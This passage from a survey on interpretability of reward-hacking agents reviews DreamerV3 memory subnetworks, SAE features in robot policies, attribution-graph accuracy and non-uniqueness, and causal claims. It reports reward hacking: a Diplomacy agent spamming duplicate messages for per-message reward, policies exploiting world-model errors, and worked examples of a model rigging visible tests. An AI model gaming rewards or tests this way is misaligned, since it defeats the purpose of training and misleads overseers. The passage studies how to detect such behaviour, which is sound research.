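DreamerV3 is a game-playing agent with a memory that it updates at every step. Following the description in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), with the symbols changed to avoid confusion with SAE features, the update is

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1},\, s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})$$

where $m$ is the memory, $s$ is a compact summary of what the agent observed and $a$ is its action. An action can therefore influence later behaviour through memory even if it changes nothing on the screen.

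The agent also learns to predict how the game will continue and how much reward it will give, and its policy trains entirely on these imagined continuations. This gives the policy another way to hack the reward, by exploiting errors in the predictions. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports imagined rewards 50 times higher than the real ones in a maze task with little feedback.

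Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the parts of the network that store and use memories, using a differentiable method to find a mask that keeps some weights and deletes the rest. Such methods usually learn a number between 0 and 1 for each weight and penalise masks that keep many weights. The smallest subnetworks retained full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters.

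This tests whether the subnetwork is sufficient over whole runs, because to keep its score it must still store information at one step and act on it later. Sobotka also used the subnetworks to edit the agent's behaviour after training. These edits succeeded 90% of the time on average, which is further evidence that these weights matter.

However, a subnetwork that performs as well as the original may work differently. Sobotka found that masks could improve partly trained versions of the agent. Deleting weights can therefore give a network abilities it did not show before, and a search for high-performing subnetworks may find a solution that the full network was not using.

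The subnetworks also consist of weights, not features. The connections between parts of the network can be traced, but nothing labels what those parts represent. One could train an SAE on the memory and estimate how features at one step affect features at the next, using only the weights that the mask keeps. The resulting graph would have edges between time steps, which none of the language-model graphs in earlier sections needed.

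### Switching off features while a robot moves

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested SAE features in two of these policies on simulated tasks such as moving a bowl. One, OpenVLA, outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. The other, π0.5, outputs short sequences of continuous movements. Its backbone processes images and language, and a separate "action expert" produces the movements.

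Because a robot's actions don't come with words that could help label a feature, Jin and colleagues located key moments in the path of the robot's gripper, such as when it reached or released an object, and grouped similar moments into events. They then ranked features by how sharply each feature's activity changed at these events. For comparison, they ranked features by average activity and picked others at random.

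They zeroed one feature at a time while the policy controlled the robot, and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, averaged over the top few features in each group.

| Part of the policy | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
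| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

In OpenVLA, zeroing an event feature lowered performance by 19 percentage points on average, while zeroing a random feature had almost no effect. Three of the five event features tested accounted for nearly all of the drop. This is good evidence that those features influence what the robot does over a whole run.

The results for π0.5 are harder to use. Single features in the backbone had little effect, perhaps because several of them carry the same information. In the action expert, zeroing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail completely. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity rather than a sign that the features control particular events. In the action expert and OpenVLA, intervening on features chosen for their role in one task harmed other tasks about as much.

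The study's clearest example of an effect that passes through the environment came from a check on the SAEs. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any feature. At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Even at layer 31, the last one they tested, it fell to 35%. A small error could shift an action token to a different value, and these shifts accumulated. In most failed runs, the robot almost stopped moving. The camera then showed the same scene, so the policy again output a very small movement. The continuous movements of π0.5 were more robust, and its success rate stayed at or above 95% in the same test.

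An SAE can be nearly perfect on recorded inputs and still describe a policy that fails when it has to act. A feature graph built from such an SAE could be accurate for each recorded step but wrong about the trajectory. Testing the SAE in closed loop, where the policy acts on the results of its own actions, would reveal this before anyone built the graph.

Changing a feature can also alter a robot's behaviour without altering its success rate. On two tasks, multiplying a single action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 or 7.2 centimetres higher, and it still succeeded in every trial. One of these two features came from the random group. A feature involved in reward hacking might likewise change how an agent earns its reward without changing how much it earns, so an experimenter would have to measure the behaviour as well as the score.

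Jin and colleagues also scaled features in the model controlling a real robot arm, which had to approach either red or yellow bags of chips. In one late layer of the action expert, suppressing a feature more strongly left the arm farther from the bags named in the instruction. Effects at earlier layers were noisier.

These experiments measure a feature's total effect on a run, but not how it produces that effect. Replaying the images from a normal run to the ablated policy would show how the feature affects each action when actions cannot change later images. For a policy without memory, the rest of the effect must come through changes in the environment. Finding edges between features would require a further test, such as zeroing an event feature and measuring which features in later layers change on the same image.

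### Paid by the message in Diplomacy

The closest match to reward hacking among the game studies comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B, an open language model, to play it. The agent earned 1.0 for gaining a supply centre, one of the contested territories, and 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase, presumably to encourage negotiation. Fifty messages, regardless of content, therefore earned as much as gaining a supply centre.

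The agent began sending duplicate messages. This is a simple reward hack, since repeating a message adds nothing to a negotiation but still earns the 0.02 reward. More surprisingly, it also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward.

The researchers noticed the duplicate messages through an SAE feature and found the diary entries while investigating by hand. The SAE came from Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, rather than from the agent. They ran Gemma on the game transcripts, recorded which of its features were active on the agent's text, and looked for features whose activity changed during training. Two features tracked the duplicate messages and the duplicate diary entries, and a simple keyword search confirmed that both kinds of duplicate were present.

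The method is useful for finding odd behaviour in thousands of long transcripts. However, a feature active when Gemma reads a repeated message is not part of the computation that made Qwen repeat it. Yan and colleagues accept that causal relationships remain largely untested. In their one intervention, they added descriptions of ten behaviours to an untrained agent's instructions. This raised the agent's average score by 14%, but it did not test any single feature or explain the repeated messages.

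Yan and colleagues suggest that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. If so, the agent may have learned something like "repeat the last thing you wrote", which applies to both messages and diary entries. This would resemble the model with the planted goal, where one group of features supported both rewarded and unrewarded habits.

The training method offers another explanation. GRPO compares the total reward $R$ of each trajectory with the average of its group of $K$ trajectories:

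$$A(\tau_i) = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(\tau_j)$$

Every action in trajectory $\tau_i$ gets the same credit, $A(\tau_i)$. If games with many duplicate messages also happened to contain duplicate diary entries, training would have made both more likely, even if the agent produced them in separate ways.

The repetition could also spread through the agent's message history, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. A history full of repeated messages may lead the agent to repeat a diary entry. Researchers could test this by deleting the duplicate messages before the agent writes in its diary. If the duplicate diary entries disappeared, the link between the two behaviours would run through the agent's own earlier output, and no single forward pass would contain it.

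### The Pong agent that watches the wrong object

The Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle has also learned an unintended strategy, although its reward is correct. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) explain how this shortcut arises in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. The game's built-in opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated. The agent can therefore reach the maximum score in training by relying on the paddle instead of the ball. When the researchers hide the opponent, the agent moves the wrong way and misses the ball.

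An ordinary explanation of the agent's choice, a map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, did not reveal the problem. The map suggested that the agent had learned that it should return the ball. Hiding the paddle is more informative because it separates two things that normally occur together.

Dillies and colleagues propose giving agents a correct causal model of the game. Their tool, COMET, finds equations for how each object moves by examining the simulated games console's memory. The resulting causal graph describes Pong, not the agent. COMET also made a mistake much like the agent's. It treated the opponent's speed as equal to the ball's, because the two match most of the time and this rule is simpler than the true one. Dillies and colleagues note that changing the ball's speed and watching the paddle would expose the error.

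In a feature graph of the agent, the shortcut should appear as a strong edge from the opponent's paddle to the chosen move and a weak one from the ball. The nodes may not be difficult to find. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reads object positions from the activations of two networks trained to simulate Pong and Breakout. Those networks predict the game instead of playing it, but a policy might represent positions in a similar way. An experimenter could replace the paddle feature's activation with one from another frame and leave the ball feature unchanged. If the agent moved to match the new paddle position, that would confirm the edge.

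### Graphs inferred from behaviour

Some researchers explain agents with causal graphs that they infer entirely from behaviour. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) starts from recorded games and a list of variables that a person can understand, such as the numbers of workers, barracks and soldiers on each side in a strategy game. For each pair of variables, it fits a statistical model that predicts how one changes given the other, controlling for the rest. It draws an edge if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

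This graph is obtained without changing the agent or the game, so interpreting it causally requires assuming that the list of variables includes every relevant one. The edges can also reflect the rules of the game instead of the agent's strategy. For example, more barracks lead to more soldiers partly because soldiers come from barracks.

Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to predict the agents' actions in four games, with accuracy ranging from 86.0% to 91.4%. A decision tree, which is not a causal model, was more accurate on the simplest game (94.1% against 91.4%) but two to six percentage points less accurate on the other three. The graphs describe behaviour fairly well, but predicting actions does not show that their arrows are causal. Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations.

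Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do intervene. They add a small random shift to every action before it takes effect and record how the total reward changes. They then summarise the whole episode in a graph with only two nodes:

$$Z \to Y, \qquad Y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$$

Here $Y$ is the total reward and $Z$ is a learned summary of the states and actions that best explains the differences in reward. They train $Z$ so that the small graph responds to the shifts nearly as the real agent and its environment do. They can see which movements mattered and when by inspecting $Z$.

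The summary showed that one agent trained to swing a pendulum upright did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another agent often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the summary correctly indicated that more torque in one direction would have prevented this. In simulated table tennis, a robot arm received less reward when it swung forward too early. Because the shifts act on a running agent, these results include effects that pass through the environment, which a one-pass graph leaves out.

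Neither method can provide information about an agent's internal components, because its data contain only what the agent observed and did. Suppose two Pong agents always make the same moves, but one computes the ball's position from the paddle's while the other looks up a stored move for each screen. Their recorded games and their responses to shifted actions would be the same, so each method would produce the same graph for both agents.

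Behavioural graphs could still help to find a hack. The method of Kekić and colleagues needs only a numerical target, so researchers could run it once with the proxy reward and once with the gold reward. They could then start their examination of the network with the actions that raise the proxy reward but lower the gold reward.

The table shows what each study found inside the agent it was trying to explain and what the study changed to test for causes. None of the studies estimated edges between an agent's features.

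| Study | Nodes inside the agent | Edges | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | SAE features | None | None |
| Sobotka | Weights | Wiring without labels | Deleting and editing weights |
| Jin and colleagues | SAE features | None | Zeroing and scaling single features |
| Yan and colleagues | None (another model's features) | None | Added instructions |
| Dillies and colleagues | None | Between variables of the game | Hiding the opponent's paddle |
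| Zhang and colleagues | None | Between variables of the game | None when learning the graph |
| Kekić and colleagues | None | From a summary of the episode to reward | Random shifts to actions |

The Diplomacy agent would be a good subject for a first feature graph of a reward-hacking game player, because its duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries are easy to count and only one of the two earns a reward. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters and the *circuit-tracer* library can handle only up to 14 billion, so researchers would probably have to train a smaller model on the same reward and check that it also learns to repeat itself. They could then draw graphs for the first token of a duplicate message and of a duplicate diary entry, and suppress any feature that appears in both while the agent plays whole games.

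## How accurate the edges are and whether the graph is unique

Even if every feature in a graph of the Diplomacy agent had the right label, the edges might wrongly predict what happens when someone suppresses a feature, or a different graph might explain the repeated messages equally well. Researchers have found evidence of both problems, mostly in small models and on simple tasks such as grammar.

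### When ablating one feature swaps two others

In many SAEs, whether a feature is active depends on the scores of other features. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ highest feature scores and sets the rest to zero. Researchers usually build feature graphs on the assumption that the same features remain active after an intervention. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li tested this assumption on small Pythia language models.

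Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and the three best scores are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.48. Ablating something in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.05, to 0.45. The third feature now takes the second one's place, so the activations change from (1.00, 0.50, 0) to (1.00, 0, 0.48). The usual graph predicts (1.00, 0.45, 0). Dividing the size of its mistake by the size of the true change gives

$$\frac{\|\widehat{\Delta z}-\Delta z\|}{\|\Delta z\|}=\frac{\sqrt{0.45^2+0.48^2}}{\sqrt{0.50^2+0.48^2}}\approx 0.95$$

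A perfect prediction would have an error of 0, and predicting no change would have an error of 1. The graph's predictions are therefore barely better than predicting no change.

Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in activations. The selection often changes because the highest-ranked unselected feature usually lies just below the cutoff. Weakening a feature by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases, whereas multiplying it by four did so in at least 95%. Researchers often test graphs with changes at least that strong.

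Li's remedy is the margin graph, named after the distance a feature's score must move before the SAE adds or drops it. Let $p$ be the scores of all the features, $z$ their activations and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the changes in score that the gradients predict. The two graphs then predict

$$\hat z_{\text{usual}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}\big(p+\widehat{\Delta p}\big)$$

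where $P$ discards the changes to features that were inactive before the intervention. In the example, the margin graph compares scores of 1.00, 0.45 and 0.48 and correctly selects the first and third features.

On the main pair of SAEs, from Pythia-70M, the median error after zeroing a feature fell from 0.739 to 0.121. The improvement came mostly from reselecting the active features. In a comparison that included milder interventions, the margin graph had an error of 0.033, while a version that tracked every feature but kept the old cutoff had an error of 0.516. The margin graph lost its advantage when Li ablated all 16 active features at once, because gradients become unreliable for such a large change. Combining reselection with integrated gradients kept the error low even then.

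The problem is much smaller in SAEs whose features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Li also tested a pair released by Samuel Marks, in which any feature with a positive score is active. The usual graph's error for this pair was only 0.075, because an activation shrinks smoothly to zero and no other feature replaces it. Anthropic's attribution graphs use JumpReLU features, which also don't compete but do jump to or from zero at their thresholds. Li did not measure a JumpReLU pair, so the size of the problem in those graphs is unknown.

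### Better features, worse predictions of behaviour

A graph that predicts the features more accurately can predict the model's behaviour less accurately. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement by inserting each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measuring how well they reproduced the ablation's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the corrected margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

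The SAE's reconstruction error explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's description of the activation changes abruptly, even if the activation has barely moved. The features that entered or left typically represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation. In the running model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value, so the excess remained.

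In a study of reward hacking, ablating a feature for visible tests might replace a later feature labelled "returns a constant" with one labelled "copies a value". The margin graph could predict this swap correctly even if the model kept cheating almost exactly as before, so the researcher has to run the model to find out whether the cheating changes. This need not be slow, since recomputing the next layer's activations exactly took less than a third as long as the margin graph for the 48 interventions that Li timed on a high-end GPU.

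Li also found that paths with several steps lost most of the influence when only the named features carried it. One test predicted the features at a middle layer and passed only those features to the next layer, where the error was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. A gradient taken through both steps, without converting the activations into features in between, had an error of 0.053. Losing this much influence makes it very hard to follow a cheat through a chain of readable steps. The missing influence would have to go through error nodes.

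### Large contributions with small effects

The last edges in a graph show what contributes to the output. Nadaf (2026) tested on reward models whether the largest contributors are also the ones whose removal affects the output most. The paper presents *reward-lens*, a software library that adapts interpretability tools to reward models.

A reward model computes its score from the final activation:

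$$r = w_r^{\top} h_{\text{final}} + b_r$$

Since $h_{\text{final}}$ is the sum of what every attention and MLP part adds, the score divides exactly into one contribution per part. Nadaf ranked the 64 parts of two open reward models by the size of these contributions. He then ranked them by activation patching, replacing each part's output on a preferred answer with its output on a worse one and measuring the change in score. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

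| Quality judged | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the helpfulness example for Skywork, the last MLP layer made the largest contribution (5.60), while the first MLP layer had the largest patching effect (30.31).

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, meaning that other parts compensate when a late one changes. That cannot explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no later layer can compensate. More likely, this layer adds similar amounts to the scores of both answers. If it added 5.6 to the preferred answer's score and 5.5 to the other's, its contribution would be 5.6, but swapping the two outputs would change the score by only 0.1.

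The two rankings also measure different things. The contributions are direct effects on the score, whereas patching the first MLP layer changes everything that later layers compute from it. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, and the study ranked whole layers, not SAE features or the edges between them. The study is a good reason not to treat a direct contribution as a total effect, but it does not show that attribution always fails. The estimates of total effects in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and in Anthropic's attribution graphs matched measured effects fairly well.

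An accurate edge may still explain very little. The feature that contributes most to an output should at least promote the token the model is about to predict. In an early attempt to explain single predictions of GPT-2 Small with gradient-based graphs, the top feature clearly did so for only two of five prompts. After "Make America Great", the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%, but the top feature promoted capitalised transition words in general. Most edges into the two successful features came from features with no clear meaning, and both also had an edge from a feature for casual exclamations.

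The objection that the earlier steps in a graph cannot explain an answer if the final step doesn't make sense is persuasive when one feature dominates. It is weaker when several vague features are involved, because they can together make a specific word more likely, as the poetry and bias features did in the model with the planted goal. Five prompts are also very few. The graphs used separate SAEs for each layer, and cross-layer transcoders have since produced paths that are easier to read.

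### Different training runs, different features

The nodes of a graph also depend on chance, because SAE training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent, easily interpreted features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. A feature for rigging a particular kind of test could easily be rare.

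The underlying question is whether the features are identifiable. If the activations really are sparse sums of certain directions, the features are identifiable when training recovers those directions, apart from their order and scale. When the directions overlap heavily, different sparse sums can give the same activation, so the activation alone doesn't determine which features produced it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compared SAEs across many seeds, models and layers. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Together, however, they occupied the same regions of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide the same regions in different ways.

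Two SAEs can produce different graphs of the same computation, as an invented example shows. One SAE has two perpendicular features, "tests are visible" and "expected values are given", each with activation 2. A later feature for cheating depends only on the first direction, so the edges into it are 2 and 0. Another SAE represents the same activation with a single feature halfway between the two, with activation 2.83. Its edge is 2.83 × cos 45°, which is also 2. The total input to the cheating feature is the same in both graphs, but only the first shows that the expected values have no effect on it.

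Li measured how much of a graph carries over from one seed to another. Rewriting each feature of one SAE as a combination of several features in the other reproduced 85% of the original graph, measured by the squared size of its edges. This fell to 47% when the second graph kept only its own active features. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered about three quarters of the loss, so much of the disagreement between seeds comes from leaving out features that were almost active. Looking for one matching feature at a time would overstate the disagreement.

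The choice of prompts can also matter. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE features that were more active when GPT-2 Small failed at a simple task. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts. The feature most strongly associated with failure, labeled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones.

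The "cryptographic keys" feature was responding to the words "the keys", which replaced "a drink" in 45 of the prompts. The model failed on 42 of those, but zeroing the feature did not help, and correct answers went from three to two. Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the audit with five seeds. In every run, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys, but the feature ranked first in only one run.

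That instability is less serious than it sounds, because the features that ranked first in the other four runs were also among the top five in the original run, with similar scores. The seeds changed the prompts but not the SAE, so differences in SAE training did not cause the instability. The failed ablation matters more, because it shows that removing a feature may not fix a failure even when the feature has a plausible label and an extremely strong association with that failure. The audit was meant as a step towards explaining failures of AI agents, but GPT-2 only had to supply one word.

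### How two graphs can both pass an ablation test

Even with one SAE and one prompt, more than one graph may fit the behaviour. Suppose five features contribute to the score of a token that begins a cheat. Feature A adds 4, B adds 1, C adds 3, D adds 2, and E subtracts 5, for a total of 5. The token that begins an honest solution scores 3, so the model cheats. A graph containing only A and B also gives the cheating token a score of 5, and so does a graph containing only C and D.

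| Features left active | Score of the cheating token | Model's choice |
|---|---:|---|
| All five | 5 | Cheat |
| Only A and B | 5 | Cheat |
| Only C and D | 5 | Cheat |
| All except A and B | 0 | Honest solution |
| All except C and D | 0 | Honest solution |

Each graph reproduces the full score exactly, so it is sufficient. Removing either pair stops the cheating, so each also seems necessary. Yet the two graphs have no features in common, and both omit E, which suppresses the cheat. On another prompt where E is inactive, the total would be 10. Removing A and B would leave a score of 5, and the model would still cheat, so a repair based on the first graph would work on the prompt used to test it but fail on this one.

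*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that such coincidences should be expected under fairly mild assumptions. The number of possible subsets grows so quickly with model size that, if their contributions are approximately additive, some very different subsets must have almost the same sum. When the model's first choice is well ahead of its second, small differences between those sums don't change the answer. The proof shows that rival circuits exist, but not that researchers' search methods would pick an accidental one.

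Researchers can check every candidate in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on simple logical functions. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several ways to interpret a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. People who agree on the nodes and edges could therefore still disagree about what the network is doing.

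Large models can also contain several real mechanisms for the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B, an open language model, has several pathways that write the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. Graphs of different pathways could then all be correct, but it would be a mistake to present any one of them as the only mechanism.

The choice of ablation can also change which parts appear to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with resampling, which replaces their activations with values from other inputs, and found that the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. This can happen when a neuron has a similar value on every input, because resampling would barely change it, while zeroing it could put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

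A graph may also fail on slightly different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than half of its attempts to transfer a circuit from one variant of a task to another succeeded. The original circuits may still be right, since the model may handle the variants differently. For hard-coding, a graph from a task with two visible tests may not apply to a task with twenty.

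A graph can also fail in the opposite way, by being too general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same across examples of a task. However, ablating one task's circuit harmed a second, unrelated task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from example to example. Preliminary results suggest that feature circuits also fail to be both consistent across examples and specific to a task. If ablating a graph of test-rigging harmed honest programming as much as it harmed test-rigging, the graph would probably describe programming in general. The coding-model study covered earlier made a comparison of this kind by measuring accuracy on tasks without flawed tests.

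### Association, intervention and counterfactual claims

Part of the disagreement about feature graphs comes from claims that go further than the experiments behind them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence for one level does not establish a claim at the next. Applied to cheating on tests, they look like this:

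| Type of claim | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the feature more active when the model cheats? | Activations from cheating and honest runs |
| Intervention | Does changing the feature change how often the model cheats? | Ablation or steering over a set of tasks |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have solved this particular task honestly if the feature had been inactive? | The same run with the feature changed, and a justified choice of what else to hold fixed |

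The "cryptographic keys" feature had strong evidence of association but failed when tested by intervention. Even when steering with a vector changes the behaviour, as with the "desperate" vector in Claude, it can remain unclear which concept matters. Joshi and colleagues stress that patching a set of components can show that the set influences the behaviour, but not that the model always needs it or has no other way to produce the behaviour.

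Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a frozen network than in most sciences, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and change only one feature. Deciding which change to make is still difficult. "If the model had not noticed the tests" could mean zeroing one feature or ten, and letting later features respond or holding them at their old values. In the example with features A to E, whether the model would have cheated without A and B depends on whether E stays active.

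An edge in an attribution graph is hard to place in one row of the table because it is a claim about the effect of intervening on the replacement model, but only a prediction about the original model.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, for example when researchers intervened on a circuit and then called it *the* circuit for a behaviour. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the mismatches potential gaps and do not conclude that the findings are wrong.

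### Graphs as hypotheses to test

Researchers who defend feature graphs can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the graphs agree on the most important features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs of the same concept across 100 prompts. The less important features varied, but those that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. This suggests that the graphs share a core set of features, although a random SAE feature is a weak baseline because it is seldom active. Gerasimov and colleagues' work on seeds supports a similar reply, since the features that changed between runs had little individual effect. They also combined features from several seeds into SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance.

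Another reply is that a useful graph need not be unique. Joshi and colleagues attribute this position to Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability methods by how well they do on practical test tasks chosen to represent a larger goal. If ablating the features in a graph reliably stops a model from rigging tests, a developer may not care whether another graph exists.

The weak point is the word "reliably". Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on it but fail on the real goal. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that stopped working when the type of data changed. Ablating A and B in the example would have the same problem, since it works only while E is active. An explanation chosen because it passes a few ablations can fail in the same way as a program written to pass a few visible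 tests.

The most convincing defence of a graph is that it provides hypotheses to test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that Hanna and Ameisen's research on planning set two falsifiable conditions. The model had to represent a planned word before writing it, and that representation had to affect what the model wrote. A graph helps by identifying which of many thousands of features to test, and it took between a few seconds and two minutes to produce for the models Hanna and Ameisen studied. Nadaf likewise recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims.

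Under this approach, an inaccurate edge wastes an experiment but does not by itself lead to a false conclusion. Non-uniqueness is harder to handle, because a successful experiment may confirm the predictions of several graphs. The solution is to look for interventions for which those predictions differ. The graph containing only A and B implies that C and D don't matter. The usual test of sufficiency removes everything outside the graph, including C, D and E, and the score stays at 5. Removing C and D but leaving E in place lowers the score to 0, which shows that the graph is incomplete.

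Researchers cannot test every combination of features in a large model. They could instead build a second graph of the same cheat, using a different SAE seed or a looser pruning threshold, to get a short list of features to remove while leaving the rest of the model intact.
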